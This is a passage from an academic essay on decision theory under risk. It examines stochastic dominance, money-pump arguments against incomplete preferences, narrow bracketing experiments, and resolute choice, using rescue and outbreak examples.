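Dominance does not rule out tossing a fair coin to choose between the two rescues. The toss gives a 0.505 chance of saving at least ten people and a 0.25 chance of saving a thousand, and neither rescue dominates it. But a third option can make a toss a mistake. Suppose B gives 1 for certain, C gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, and D gives 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. D dominates a coin toss between B and C.

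| Chance of | B | C | D | Coin toss between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| at least 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

B, C and D are all undominated, because in each pair one option gives a better chance of at least 1 and the other gives a better chance of 2. But D dominates a coin toss between B and C. An agent who thinks B and C are both permissible, and so tosses a coin between them, gets worse chances than D offers.

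Requiring E-admissibility does not help. If 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of 0, $v$ and 1, then B is best when $v$ is above 0.6, C when it is below 0.4, and D in between, so all three are E-admissible. The toss has an expected utility of $0.25 + 0.5v$ and D has $0.30 + 0.5v$, so tossing loses the agent 0.05 in expected utility whatever the value of $v$.

The same problem arises with a slightly biased coin, because D dominates any random choice between B and C that gives B a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. D also dominates picking one of the three at random with equal probability, which gives a 0.77 chance of at least 1 and a 0.27 chance of 2. More lopsided odds can avoid the problem. If the agent picks B with probability 0.7 and C otherwise, the chance of getting at least 1 is 0.85, which is higher than D's.

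Bradley gives a similar example with payoffs in two states. One act pays 2 in the first state and −2 in the second, another pays the reverse, and a third pays 1 in both. An equal mixture of the first two pays 0 on average in each state, which is worse than the third act's 1. He concludes that a rule may permit two acts without permitting every mixture of them.

An agent can avoid this problem by treating each way of randomising as a separate option and testing it for dominance before using it. The agent will then reject the toss between B and C but still regard both B and C as permissible. Tarsney's principle already requires the agent to reject the toss if the toss counts as an available option, but an agent who decides to toss a coin only after finding the choice too hard may never test the toss for dominance.

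The same loss can occur without a coin. Suppose a thousand people each face this choice, and half of them take B and half take C. On average, 250 get nothing and 250 get 2. If all of them had taken D, on average 200 would get nothing and 300 would get 2. If they had no preference between B and C and picked arbitrarily, they would all have had better chances by agreeing on D. This is no criticism of people who chose B because they value safety or C because they want the larger prize.

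## Being led to a worse lottery by two permitted trades

Picking arbitrarily between undominated options can also go wrong when one agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose an agent is preparing the improved smaller rescue, which would save eleven people instead of ten. They can keep it or swap it for the larger rescue. If they swap, they can then keep the larger rescue or swap it for the original smaller rescue. Two swaps would leave them with the ten-life version, although they could have kept the eleven-life version.

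Dominance does not rank either pair, so the sufficiency claim permits each swap. But an agent who makes both swaps ends up with a lottery that their original one dominates. The average number of people saved falls by about half a life, and the loss could be much larger. Dominance also doesn't rank the larger rescue against a version of the smaller one that would save 999 people. An agent who starts with that version can therefore swap it for the larger rescue, then swap that for the ten-life version, which reduces the average number saved from 509 to 5.

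A sequence of this kind is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. He tries to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. The agent has to know in advance which choices they will face, because losing to someone with better information is not a sign of irrationality.

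His target here is an agent with preferential gaps, who prefers eleven lives to ten at the same probability but has a gap between the larger rescue and each version of the smaller. (The small-improvement argument relies on the same pattern, and van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which it reveals incompleteness.)

### Required and permitted trades

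The best-known money pump exploits cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each trade, so after three trades the professor is back to the original contract with $60 less. Refusing any of the trades would go against the professor's preferences.

Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The two swaps between rescues form a non-forcing pump, because rationality permits both swaps but doesn't require them. He admits that non-forcing pumps are implausible as ways to exploit people. The agent might stop after one swap, and the exploiter would then have given up the larger rescue for the smaller.

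To show that gaps are irrational, Gustafsson therefore needs a pump whose trades the agent is required to make. He first argues that a rational agent would refuse to give up the eleven-life version. He then shows that the caution behind this refusal leads the agent to a loss in another case.

### Foresight and precaution

An agent with foresight can use *backward induction*, predicting their later choices and taking those predictions into account now. This is enough to stop the dean, because the professor predicts that they would pay to get contract A back at the end, and so stops trading when they hold C. (Gustafsson has other pumps for cyclic preferences that work despite foresight.) In the rescue case, backward induction doesn't settle what to do, because the agent has a gap between the larger rescue and the ten-life version and might choose either.

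Gustafsson uses four principles to argue that the agent should not get that far:

- *The irrationality of single sourings.* It is irrational to make a sequence of choices that knowingly ends with a slightly worse version of something one could have had.
- *Rational decomposition.* If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational but a sequence of their choices is, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
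- *Decision-tree separability.* Whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- *Future-choice independence.* Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

A "souring" of an option is a version that is certainly worse in some respect. The ten-life version is worse than the eleven-life version only if the rescue succeeds, but the agent still prefers the eleven-life version, so the same reasoning applies.

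Suppose the agent's gaps are not irrational and the agent makes both swaps. The sequence is irrational, so one of the swaps must be irrational. The second swap, from the larger rescue to the ten-life version, is not, because the agent has a gap between those two options and, by separability, the eleven-life version no longer matters. So the first swap, which gave up the eleven-life version for the larger rescue, must be irrational. By future-choice independence, it is irrational even if the agent would have kept the larger rescue.

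Gustafsson calls the resulting requirement Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can either take X or go on to choose between Y and a worse version of X. The agent must take X unless they prefer Y to the worse version. Gustafsson also defends a more general rule, precautionary backward induction. This rule forbids an option that could lead to something worse than a possible result of the alternative, if the alternative could not lead to anything worse than a possible result of the option. A result counts as possible only if the agent could reach it without later choosing irrationally.

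Włodek Rabinowicz objects to rational decomposition because an agent with gaps may be undecided between several complete rankings. Some rankings favour giving up the eleven-life version for the larger rescue, and others favour giving up the larger rescue for the ten-life version, but none favours doing both. Each swap could therefore be acceptable even though the sequence is not. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence could not guide the agent unless it forbade something at some particular moment.

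### A pump for cautious agents

Now suppose the agent starts with a version of the smaller rescue that would save twelve people with probability 0.51. They know they will get up to four offers in sequence. Accepting an offer ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves them with the twelve-life version. The table applies Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump to the rescues. It is easiest to read from the bottom up, because each prediction depends on the later ones.

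| Offer | If accepted | Possible results of refusing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | eleven lives at 0.51 | ten at 0.51, or a thousand at 0.50 | accept |
| Second | ten lives at 0.51 | a thousand at 0.50 | either |
| Third | a thousand lives at 0.50 | twelve at 0.51, or 999 at 0.50 | accept |
| Fourth | 999 lives at 0.50 | twelve at 0.51 | either |

The agent has a gap between the two possible results of the fourth offer, so they might accept it. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave them with 999 lives instead of a thousand and could not lead to anything they prefer to the thousand, so precaution requires them to accept it. Similarly, refusing the first offer could leave them with ten lives instead of eleven and could not lead to anything they prefer to the eleven. In this forcing pump, they therefore accept the eleven-life version, although they could have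 kept the twelve-life version by refusing every offer.

Backward induction is controversial. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* points out that it usually assumes agents would still trust their own rationality after acting irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this assumption by showing that the agent could not rationally reach the fourth offer, then the third, then the second. He needs the agent to trust their rationality only at points they can reach without a mistake.

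The precaution principle is harder to defend. The agent's preferences allow them to refuse all four offers. They accept the eleven-life version only because they can't rule out choosing badly later, even though those choices would be up to them. Someone who knew how they would break each tie would seem to have nothing to guard against.

Gustafsson replies to this objection that his four principles make no assumptions about what the agent expects to do, so confidence about the later choice makes no difference. He grants that the argument would fail if rationality required the agent to follow their tie-breaking rule, but says that this requirement would violate separability.

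This reply is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. In a simple choice between the eleven-life version and the larger rescue, choosing the larger rescue is not irrational. According to the precaution principle, that choice becomes irrational if the agent could later swap the larger rescue for the ten-life version, even if they are certain they wouldn't.

### Trading only for something better

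A simpler way to avoid the two-swap pump is to trade only for things one strictly prefers. John Wentworth describes agents who do this. An agent with the eleven-life version would refuse the larger rescue, because they don't prefer it. The policy also protects the agent from the four offers, since they prefer none of these to the twelve-life version.

But the policy fails when the swaps lead to an improvement. Suppose the agent starts with the ten-life version and can swap it for the larger rescue, then swap that for the eleven-life version. They prefer the eleven-life version to the ten-life version, but they can reach it only through the larger rescue, which they do not prefer to the ten-life version. They therefore keep the ten-life version, even though the eleven-life version is available and dominates it.

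This agent's loss is as real as a loss from exploitation and can be as large, though it may seem wrong to call them exploited because nobody has taken anything from them. If the final swap were for the version that saves 999 people, the agent would still keep the ten-life version. Persuading them to accept the larger rescue would not help, because they would then refuse to swap it for the 999-life version.

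### Remembering the options one turned down

In the forum post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a less restrictive rule, under which agents never choose an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they previously turned down. The title refers to supposed theorems that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley argues that agents with gaps can avoid such strategies by following this rule.

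An agent who gives up the eleven-life version for the larger rescue is not allowed to then take the ten-life version. They can end up with the eleven-life version or the larger rescue, and neither dominates the other. The rule also lets an agent trade without a strict preference, so someone who starts with the ten-life version may swap it for the larger rescue, and then swap the larger rescue for the eleven-life version.

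Taken literally, the rule does not require that agent to make the first of these swaps, because they have not yet turned down anything better than the ten-life version. The agent also needs to look ahead and treat refusing the larger rescue as turning down everything it would have led to. The rule then forbids keeping the ten-life version, because doing so would mean turning down the eleven-life version. With this addition, Thornley's rule handles both cases.

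It also handles the four offers. An agent who has refused a thousand lives will not accept 999 at the same probability, and an agent who has refused eleven will not accept ten. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the twelve-life version or to the larger rescue. Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction now requires the agent to refuse the eleven-life version, because the twelve-life version is better and the larger rescue is not worse.

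The rule never requires the agent to pass over one option for another they like less. If it excludes an option because the agent turned down something better, then, by transitivity, it also excludes anything worse than that option. An agent who looks ahead also always has a permitted option, because they can aim for a final lottery that no other reachable lottery beats.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* builds similar protection into a general rule for choice. Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016) does so too, with a rule based on all the coherent completions of an agent's preferences. Kaivanto says this rule is immune to Peterson's "weak money pump".

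Thornley's rule violates separability. Two agents may face the same choice between the larger rescue and the ten-life version, but only the one who gave up the eleven-life version has to keep the larger rescue. Gustafsson would say that the eleven-life version is now a sunk cost. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* instead identifies separability as the critical assumption behind money pump arguments.

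The comparison with sunk costs is weaker than it looks. People who finish a bad project because they have already spent money on it choose something worse than stopping. An agent who follows Thornley's rule uses the past only when they have no preference between the options. Gustafsson needs separability to show that gaps are irrational, but an agent with gaps has a good reason to reject separability, because remembering past options prevents losses and never leads to a worse choice.

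### Acting as if preferences were complete

Some critics object that an agent who follows Thornley's rule behaves just like one with complete preferences. The gaps in its preferences would then exist only in how it represents the options internally, and an observer could describe it as valuing the unranked options equally.

The claim about equal value is mistaken. An agent who was indifferent between the larger rescue and the eleven-life version would prefer the larger rescue to the ten-life version, so they would never trade the larger rescue for the ten-life version. An agent who follows Thornley's rule may make that trade if they were given the larger rescue at the start and have not turned down anything better than the ten-life version.

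Unexpected offers can also reveal the gaps. Suppose the agent chooses the ten-life version over the larger rescue, then unexpectedly gets a choice between the larger rescue and the eleven-life version. Thornley's rule allows them to choose the larger rescue, because it isn't worse than anything they have turned down. If they do, no complete and transitive ranking fits both choices. Any such ranking that puts the ten-life version at least as high as the larger rescue must put the eleven-life version above the larger rescue.

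The objection is more successful when the agent knows the whole sequence in advance. The agent then ends up with a lottery that no other reachable lottery dominates, and some complete ranking always puts such a lottery first. But different sequences may require different rankings. The ranking also may not be an expected utility ranking, because an undominated lottery can be one that every increasing utility function ranks below some alternative, though not always the same one, as with the three-outcome lottery A.

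A critic could still include each option's history in its description, so that "the larger rescue after giving up eleven lives" differs from "the larger rescue after giving up nothing". The agent might then have a complete ranking of these longer descriptions. But *Money-Pump Arguments* explains that this is too easy, because every sequence of choices would be compatible with the axioms if there were no limits on redescribing outcomes. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them.

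Even where the objection is right, it does not support the case against gaps in preferences. If agents with gaps can choose as well as agents with complete preferences in every sequence of choices they foresee, the money pump gives them no reason to fill the gaps.

### Pumping oneself without being irrational

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* defends agents with gaps differently. It accepts something like separability but denies that an agent who swaps twice is less rational than one who doesn't.

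Its argument compares two agents who must each choose between the ten-life version and the larger rescue. The first has already given up the eleven-life version. The second has given up an improved larger rescue, which would have saved 1,001 people with probability 0.50. If pumping oneself is irrational, the first agent should choose the larger rescue and the second should choose the ten-life version. But if only the available options matter, the two agents can't be rationally required to choose differently.

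One could say that the sequence is irrational even though each choice in it is rational. The paper argues that the agent then has conflicting assessments when choosing. If the assessment of the single choice always takes priority, the assessment of the sequence never affects what the agent should choose. Otherwise, past options matter after all.

The paper concludes that knowingly ending up with a worse result need not be less rational, and supports this with a game between two players. If we apply the game to the rescues, the players are two coordinators who have the same preferences, with the same gaps. One chooses a rescue, and the other decides whether to keep it or switch to a slightly worse version of the alternative.

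| Initial choice | If the second coordinator keeps it | If the second coordinator switches |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller rescue | eleven lives at 0.51 | 999 lives at 0.50 |
| Larger rescue | a thousand lives at 0.50 | ten lives at 0.51 |

If the coordinators choose the larger rescue and then switch, they end up with the ten-life version, though both prefer the eleven-life version. Neither could have reached a result they prefer by changing only their own decision, because there is a gap between the ten-life version and each result that change could have produced. The paper compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each choose rationally end up with a result that is worse for both. The paper argues that if the coordinators are not irrational, neither is a single agent who makes the same two decisions at different times.

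The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is limited, because each prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other does, while the coordinators have no reason to switch. They could agree never to switch, and keeping the agreement would not require either of them to act against a preference. A single agent can make the same decision even more easily.

The paper says that an agent may adopt Thornley's rule and use past options to choose between seemingly incomparable ones, but denies that rationality requires it. That is a fair account of the individual choices, but the double swap can still do harm. Whenever the smaller rescue succeeds, one more person dies than if the agent had kept the eleven-life version. An agent who cares about saving lives therefore has a good reason to adopt the rule, whether or not rationality requires it.

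### Permissive rules with complete preferences

The sufficiency claim permits both swaps, but an agent who accepts it may still have complete preferences, and such an agent will not make both. Someone who prefers the larger rescue to both versions of the smaller one will swap the eleven-life version for the larger rescue and then keep it. Someone who prefers both versions of the smaller rescue to the larger one will never give up the eleven-life version. Someone who is indifferent between the larger rescue and the ten-life version prefers the eleven-life version to both, and so keeps it.

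Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences and never chooses an option when they prefer another available one. They would make both swaps only if they found the larger rescue at least as good as the eleven-life version, and the ten-life version at least as good as the larger rescue. By transitivity, they would then find the ten-life version at least as good as the eleven-life version, which contradicts their preference for saving more people. An agent with incomplete preferences can make both swaps without this contradiction, because they may not consider an option worse than another, yet not consider it at least as good either.

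Complete preferences do not protect an agent from every money pump. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) accept that agents with complete preferences are immune to the pumps in Gustafsson's book and in his forthcoming paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, but they construct another pump for agents who prefer known chances to unknown ones. In one example, a patient can have a well-studied procedure with a 50 percent chance of success or one of two untested procedures, exactly one of which would work. An ambiguity-averse patient prefers the well-studied procedure to either untested one.

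Suppose this patient could learn whether the well-studied procedure and the first untested one would have the same result. If the results would be the same, the patient has no reason to prefer either procedure. Suppose the patient would also be indifferent after learning that the results would differ, which means that exactly one procedure would work. The patient then knows that either answer would remove their preference for the well-studied procedure.

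Now suppose the well-studied procedure has a small fee and the untested one is free. After hearing either answer, the patient would switch to the untested procedure to save the fee. Before hearing the answer, they still prefer the well-studied procedure, even if they have to pay a second small fee. They therefore pay the second fee to avoid hearing the answer, although they could have heard it, kept the well-studied procedure and paid only the first fee.

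Elga and Gustafsson's proof also covers patients who would not be indifferent after hearing that the results differ. It doesn't need the precaution principle, because the patient's own preferences determine what they would do after each answer. But Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that anyone who infers irrationality from a money pump must still answer the many objections to that inference.

This pump does not arise in the rescues, because the agent knows all the probabilities. However, the sufficiency claim allows complete preferences that violate the independence axiom, and agents with such preferences face a different danger. For example, an agent might prefer saving one life for certain to a chance of saving ten, but reverse that preference when both probabilities are halved. Gustafsson has a separate money-pump argument against violations of independence, which assumes that the agent's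 preferences are complete.

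## Judging two gambles together or one at a time

An agent who faces two choices at once and judges each separately can also end up with a dominated lottery, even without making any trades. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students two hypothetical choices and told them to examine both before answering.

| Choice | Option | Share who took it |
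|---|---|---|
| First | sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | 25% chance of gaining $1,000 | 16% |
| Second | sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | 75% chance of losing $1,000 | 87% |

Neither choice contains a dominated option on its own, but 73 percent of the students chose a dominated combination. They took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25 percent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3 percent chose that combination. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined lotteries to another 86 respondents, all of them chose the better one.

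People still made the mistake when real money was at stake. Another 126 people faced the same choices with the amounts divided by fifty, plus a third choice that kept the overall result positive, and one in ten of them played for real. Sixty percent chose the dominated combination, and 6 percent chose the one that dominates it.

The better combination does not pay more in every state. If the two gambles are independent, there is a 3 in 16 chance that the risky gain fails and the risky loss costs nothing, which leaves the popular combination $240 up and the better one $750 down. The case against the popular combination is therefore the same as the case against the Heads ticket, and it requires the agent to care only about the probabilities of the totals.

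### A theorem about separate judgement

The risky gain is the risky loss with $1,000 added to each outcome. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people are cautious about gains but gamble to avoid losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) prove in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that almost any change in caution can lead someone who judges gambles one at a time to choose a dominated combination.

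They call someone who judges each choice without regard to the others a narrow bracketer. They assume that this person has complete preferences, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent $c(L)$ for every lottery $L$, meaning a sure amount that is exactly as good. The risk premium is the average money the person would give up to avoid the risk:

$$\pi(L) = E[L] - c(L).$$

Suppose that adding a fixed amount $k$ to every outcome of $L$ raises the premium. Offer the person $L$ or a sure amount just below $c(L)$, and they take $L$. Offer them $L+k$ or a sure amount just above $c(L+k)$, and they take the sure amount. If they reversed both choices, they would face exactly the same risk, but their total would be higher by almost

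$$k + c(L) - c(L+k) = \pi(L+k) - \pi(L).$$

The person therefore chooses a dominated combination, and loses nearly the whole difference between the two premiums.

This can happen to someone who never seeks risk. Suppose the agent whose utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of lives saved judges rescues in two villages separately. In the first village, they can save three people for certain, or save either ten or none with equal probability. In the second, they can save 104 for certain, or either 100 or 110 with equal probability. They choose the certain rescue in the first village and the gamble in the second, which saves 103 or 113 people in total. The opposite choices would save 104 or 114.

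Among expected utility maximisers who judge gambles separately, only those with constant absolute risk aversion, including those who are risk-neutral, never choose a dominated combination. Their risk premium stays the same when a fixed amount is added to every outcome of a lottery, so independent gambles never affect how they should choose. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that everyone else will choose a dominated combination from some pair of choices if they have even a slight tendency to judge choices separately. This holds even for an agent who gives 99 percent of the weight to the total and 1 percent to the separate results.

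The theorem does not directly cover agents with preferential gaps, because they may have no certainty equivalents. But an agent who relies on dominance alone can choose a dominated combination even without a specially constructed pair of lotteries. Neither of Tversky and Kahneman's choices contains a dominated option, so the sufficiency claim, applied to each choice separately, permits all four combinations, including the dominated one.

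### How often people choose the dominated combination

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. When payments were real, they used amounts such as £2.40 and £10, and told participants about a £22 attendance fee a day in advance so that losses would feel like losses. They also surveyed a representative American sample using hypothetical amounts, and added new pairs of choices in which the dominated combination paid $50 or $75 less on average than the one that dominated it. Some groups saw two separate choices, while others saw a single list of the four combinations with the totals already worked out.

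| Group | Took the dominated combination, choices shown separately | Took it, totals shown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real amounts | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical amounts | 54% | not tested |
| Survey, original pair | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, pair giving up $50 | 50% | 29% |
| Survey, pair giving up $75 | 40% | 4% |

In most rows, showing people the totals nearly eliminated the mistake. People who choose the dominated combination therefore seem not to have added up the results, and their choices are not evidence that they reject dominance. The exception is the 29 percent who, even when shown both totals, chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing over an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker cannot explain this result.

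From the survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people judge gambles separately in about 89 percent of cases. That estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, which is hardly plausible. A second calculation lets preferences vary freely. It uses two survey groups that faced the same set of possible totals, grouped into choices differently. People who combined their choices would have answered alike in both groups, but at most a third of the answers fit that pattern and avoid dominated combinations. The broad finding that people usually judge gambles separately therefore doesn't depend on assuming a shared utility function.

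Later experiments found the same habit. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) classify 67 to 78 percent of their subjects as judging choices separately and 3 to 28 percent as combining them, depending on the experiment. The habit also appears in choices about work. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi (2021) offered online workers extra work for extra pay and described the same totals in two ways. In one scenario, workers wanted at least $2.88 on average when the description covered the whole outcome, but only $2.07 when it covered just the extra part.

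### Applying dominance to whole plans

A plan specifies what to choose at every point a sequence of decisions may reach. An agent can apply dominance to each choice as it comes, or work out the lottery each plan produces and apply dominance to the lotteries. In Tversky and Kahneman's case, the second method rules out one of the four plans, which is to take the sure gain with the risky loss. Of the other three, taking both sure amounts loses $510 for certain, taking both gambles gives a 1 in 16 chance of gaining $1,000, and the last combines the risky gain with the sure loss. None of these three dominates another.

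Suppose the two choices come one after the other, and the agent, who knows about both from the start, has taken the sure gain. They can now choose between losing $510 overall and a gamble that leaves them either $240 up or $760 down. Neither option dominates the other, so someone who considers only the remaining options may take either. The plan rule forbids the gamble because a combination the agent has already given up dominates it. If the agent had taken the risky gain instead, the rule would permit either option in the second choice.

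When gambles are independent, the plan rule never permits an option that the rule for single choices forbids, because adding the same independent gamble to both options preserves dominance. It can do so when gambles are correlated. For example, the umbrella share is dominated on its own, but the mix of umbrella and ice-cream shares is not. An agent who first removed the dominated options from each choice would discard the umbrella share and could no longer choose the mix.

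### Should closed-off options count?

Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, sets out the dispute over whether a later choice may depend on options that are no longer available. Critics such as the economist Peter Hammond argue that people who depart from expected utility theory are liable to choose dominated plans. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina reply that every such argument assumes that the agent ignores the closed-off parts of the decision tree. (Jaffray calls this assumption consequentialism. It is close to what Gustafsson calls separability.)

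In Jaffray's example, an agent scores options by adding their best and worst possible results. The agent can take a fixed alternative now or wait. If they wait and a particular event happens, they must choose between a wide and a narrow gamble on a coin toss. The numbers below have the same structure as Jaffray's.

| Plan | No event | Event, heads | Event, tails | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
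| Take the alternative | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Wait, then the wide gamble | 9 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, then the narrow gamble | 9 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

If the event happens, the 9 is no longer possible. An agent who then ignores the 9 scores the wide gamble at 8 and the narrow one at 7, and takes the wide one. An agent who foresees this choice at the start scores waiting at 9 and the alternative at 10, and takes the alternative. But waiting and then taking the narrow gamble would have paid more than the alternative in every column.

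McClennen's solution is *resolute choice*, which means adopting the best plan at the start and carrying it out. The resolute agent waits and, if the event happens, takes the narrow gamble. Zhao summarises McClennen's case as a comparison of three drawbacks. Agents who follow whatever plan looks best at the moment may abandon it halfway. Agents who predict their own later choices may end up with a plan they would not have picked if they could have decided everything at once. Resolute agents avoid both problems but have to let the past influence what they do, which McClennen thinks is the least bad of the three.

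Being resolute is difficult because, when the time comes, the agent has to take a gamble they like less. Jaffray doubts that people can always do this, and proposes a compromise. The agent lists some undominated plans and, at each later point, vetoes those that fall short of the best option there by more than a fixed tolerance. In the example, the plan of waiting and taking the narrow gamble survives only if the tolerance is at least one point.

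People with cyclical preferences face the same problem. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses a rule that rejects an option if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option beats. Applied to the whole series of trades, the rule stops the professor from paying to return to contract A, because keeping A for free beats both paying to get it back and everything that paying to get it back beats. But at some point the professor has to turn down a trade they would prefer to make.

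An agent with incomplete preferences can carry out their plan without acting against any preference because, like an agent who follows Thornley's rule, they rely on the past only to choose between options that they do not rank. This makes resolute choice easier to defend for them than for the agent in Jaffray's example.

### Petersen's rule for incomplete preferences

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns this into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first removes every available plan that they like less than another. They also remove any plan they consider exactly as good as one already removed, and repeat this until no more plans can be removed. They may then follow any remaining plan that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another remaining plan. This last condition only breaks ties, so the rule never requires the agent to choose something they like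 less.

The main condition on preferences is that they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Preferences can satisfy this without being transitive, and those that do are exactly the ones that have a completion. Stochastic dominance satisfies it easily. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and proves that agents who follow the rule are invulnerable under several ways of looking ahead:

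- Agents who reconsider all their plans at each step are invulnerable if they know the decision tree. With chance events in the tree, the proof also requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That fails if, for instance, somebody predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction.
- Agents who reason backwards from the end do not need this extra condition. They do need the tie-breaker, because backward reasoning can otherwise still lead them to a plan that is worse than another they could have followed.
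- Resolute agents are invulnerable by construction, since they never depart from a plan that was acceptable at the start.

All of this protects the agent only from plans that are worse by the agent's own preferences. Petersen's rule forbids choosing the sure gain together with the risky loss, but it permits the smaller rescue, as the sufficiency claim does.

### Does planning close the gaps?

Petersen uses the term *trammelling* for a gradual version of the objection that an agent who remembers past options behaves just like one with complete preferences. The more options the agent has turned down, the less freedom they have left. Suppose an agent keeps choosing the larger rescue while unexpectedly being offered other versions of the smaller one, each with a probability of 0.51. Once they have turned down a version that would save 500 people, they may no longer take one that would save 499.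 Once they have turned down the 999-life version, they may take that version if it comes up again, but no smaller one. To an observer, this agent seems to prefer the larger rescue to nearly everything else on offer.

Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent knows the whole decision tree in advance. A mule that cannot rank hay against water is free to go either way at the start. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice does not show that it prefers hay.

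A commenter on the post objects that this only moves the trammelling to the first moment. After choosing a plan, the agent behaves as though their preferences were complete, and for some purposes that behaviour is what matters. The agent does behave this way, but this does not show that their preferences have changed, because they might choose a different plan if given the same tree again. A rescuer loses nothing by committing to a plan, since this excludes only plans they have decided not to follow. The commitment is a problem only if someone else is relying on the agent to remain undecided.

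Unforeseen offers are harder to handle. Petersen proves that no gap closes if the agent's knowledge of the tree grows without adding new outcomes. When new outcomes do appear, gaps may close, but the proof limits how far the agent's choices can narrow. If the outcomes fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but no two from different groups, it always remains free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are groups.

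Stochastic dominance does not generally allow such a sorting. A 0.51 chance of saving a thousand people dominates both rescues, so it would have to share a group with each of them, but the rescues cannot share a group with each other. A weaker result from Petersen still applies, and it leaves the agent free to choose among options that are unranked against one another, as long as none of them is worse than an option the agent has ever been able to choose. How much freedom that leaves depends on the offers the agent receives.

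### Zhao's series of decisions

Petersen's rule lets an agent consider a whole series of choices together and still be as cautious as they like. If Zhao's argument for maximising expected value, discussed earlier with the rescues, is right, only the most risk-averse agents have this freedom. In one of his cases, a disease has infected a thousand people, and the risky response has an even chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves no one, while the safe response saves exactly 400. Many people would choose the safe response in a single outbreak, but Zhao expects nearly all of them to prefer the risky response throughout a long series of independent outbreaks.

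Zhao relies on a theorem by Stephen Ross. An agent with utility function $U$ will accept any sufficiently long series of independent, favourable gambles if

$$\lim_{x\to-\infty} U(x)\,e^{ax} = 0 \quad\text{for every } a>0,$$

which means that utility must not fall exponentially as losses grow. The series also has to be well behaved. For example, no single decision may have stakes that swamp all the others.

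The condition excludes agents with constant absolute risk aversion. These are also the agents who can judge gambles separately without harm. For them, the expected utility of a series is, apart from its sign, a product with one factor per gamble, so if they refuse a gamble once, they refuse any number of copies. Zhao calls such people extraordinarily risk-averse. They need not seem so in a single outbreak, where a constant risk aversion of just over 0.0008 per life is enough to make them prefer the safe response. The description fits better when far more lives are at stake.

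The probability that the risky responses save fewer people than the safe ones depends on the number of outbreaks. It is about 1.8 percent over a hundred outbreaks (Zhao gives 2.8 percent, which appears to include ties), 17 percent over ten, and 50 percent over three, which is no better than in a single outbreak. A short series therefore gives a cautious person little reason to change their mind.

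The agent with logarithmic utility, who here adds up the lives saved across the whole series, prefers all safe responses to all risky ones if there are five outbreaks, and all risky responses to all safe ones if there are six. But the agent could also choose a plan that mixes safe and risky responses.

| Plan for six outbreaks | Average number saved | Number saved for certain that the agent would consider equally good |
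|---|---|---|
| Safe every time | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Risky every time | 3,000 | about 2,464 |
| Safe once, risky five times | 2,900 | about 2,623 |

This agent does best by playing safe once, which guarantees that at least 400 people survive, and taking the risk in the other five. Zhao's principle compares only consistent risk-taking with consistent caution. If the agent should follow the best plan, as resolute choice requires, then the argument does not lead to maximising expected value in a short series. In a long series the difference disappears. Over a hundred outbreaks, a safe response saves a hundred fewer lives on average than a risky one, and it protects against a disaster that almost certainly won't happen.

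Zhao accepts that short series are a limitation. Someone near the end of their life, with few decisions left, may have no reason to follow the policy, so an older official could be right to play safe where a younger one should take the risk. That holds only if the older official leaves out the people they saved earlier. If the logarithmic agent counts them, they prefer the risky response even in their last decision, provided they have already saved at least 800 people. Counting those lives takes no resolve, because they are results of earlier choices rather than options that are no longer available. Hammond's side can therefore count them too. As Jaffray points out, for an expected utility maximiser the plan that was best at the start is still best later. Zhao therefore needs resolute choice mainly for people who judge each decision on its own, or whose attitude to risk doesn't fit expected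 utility theory.

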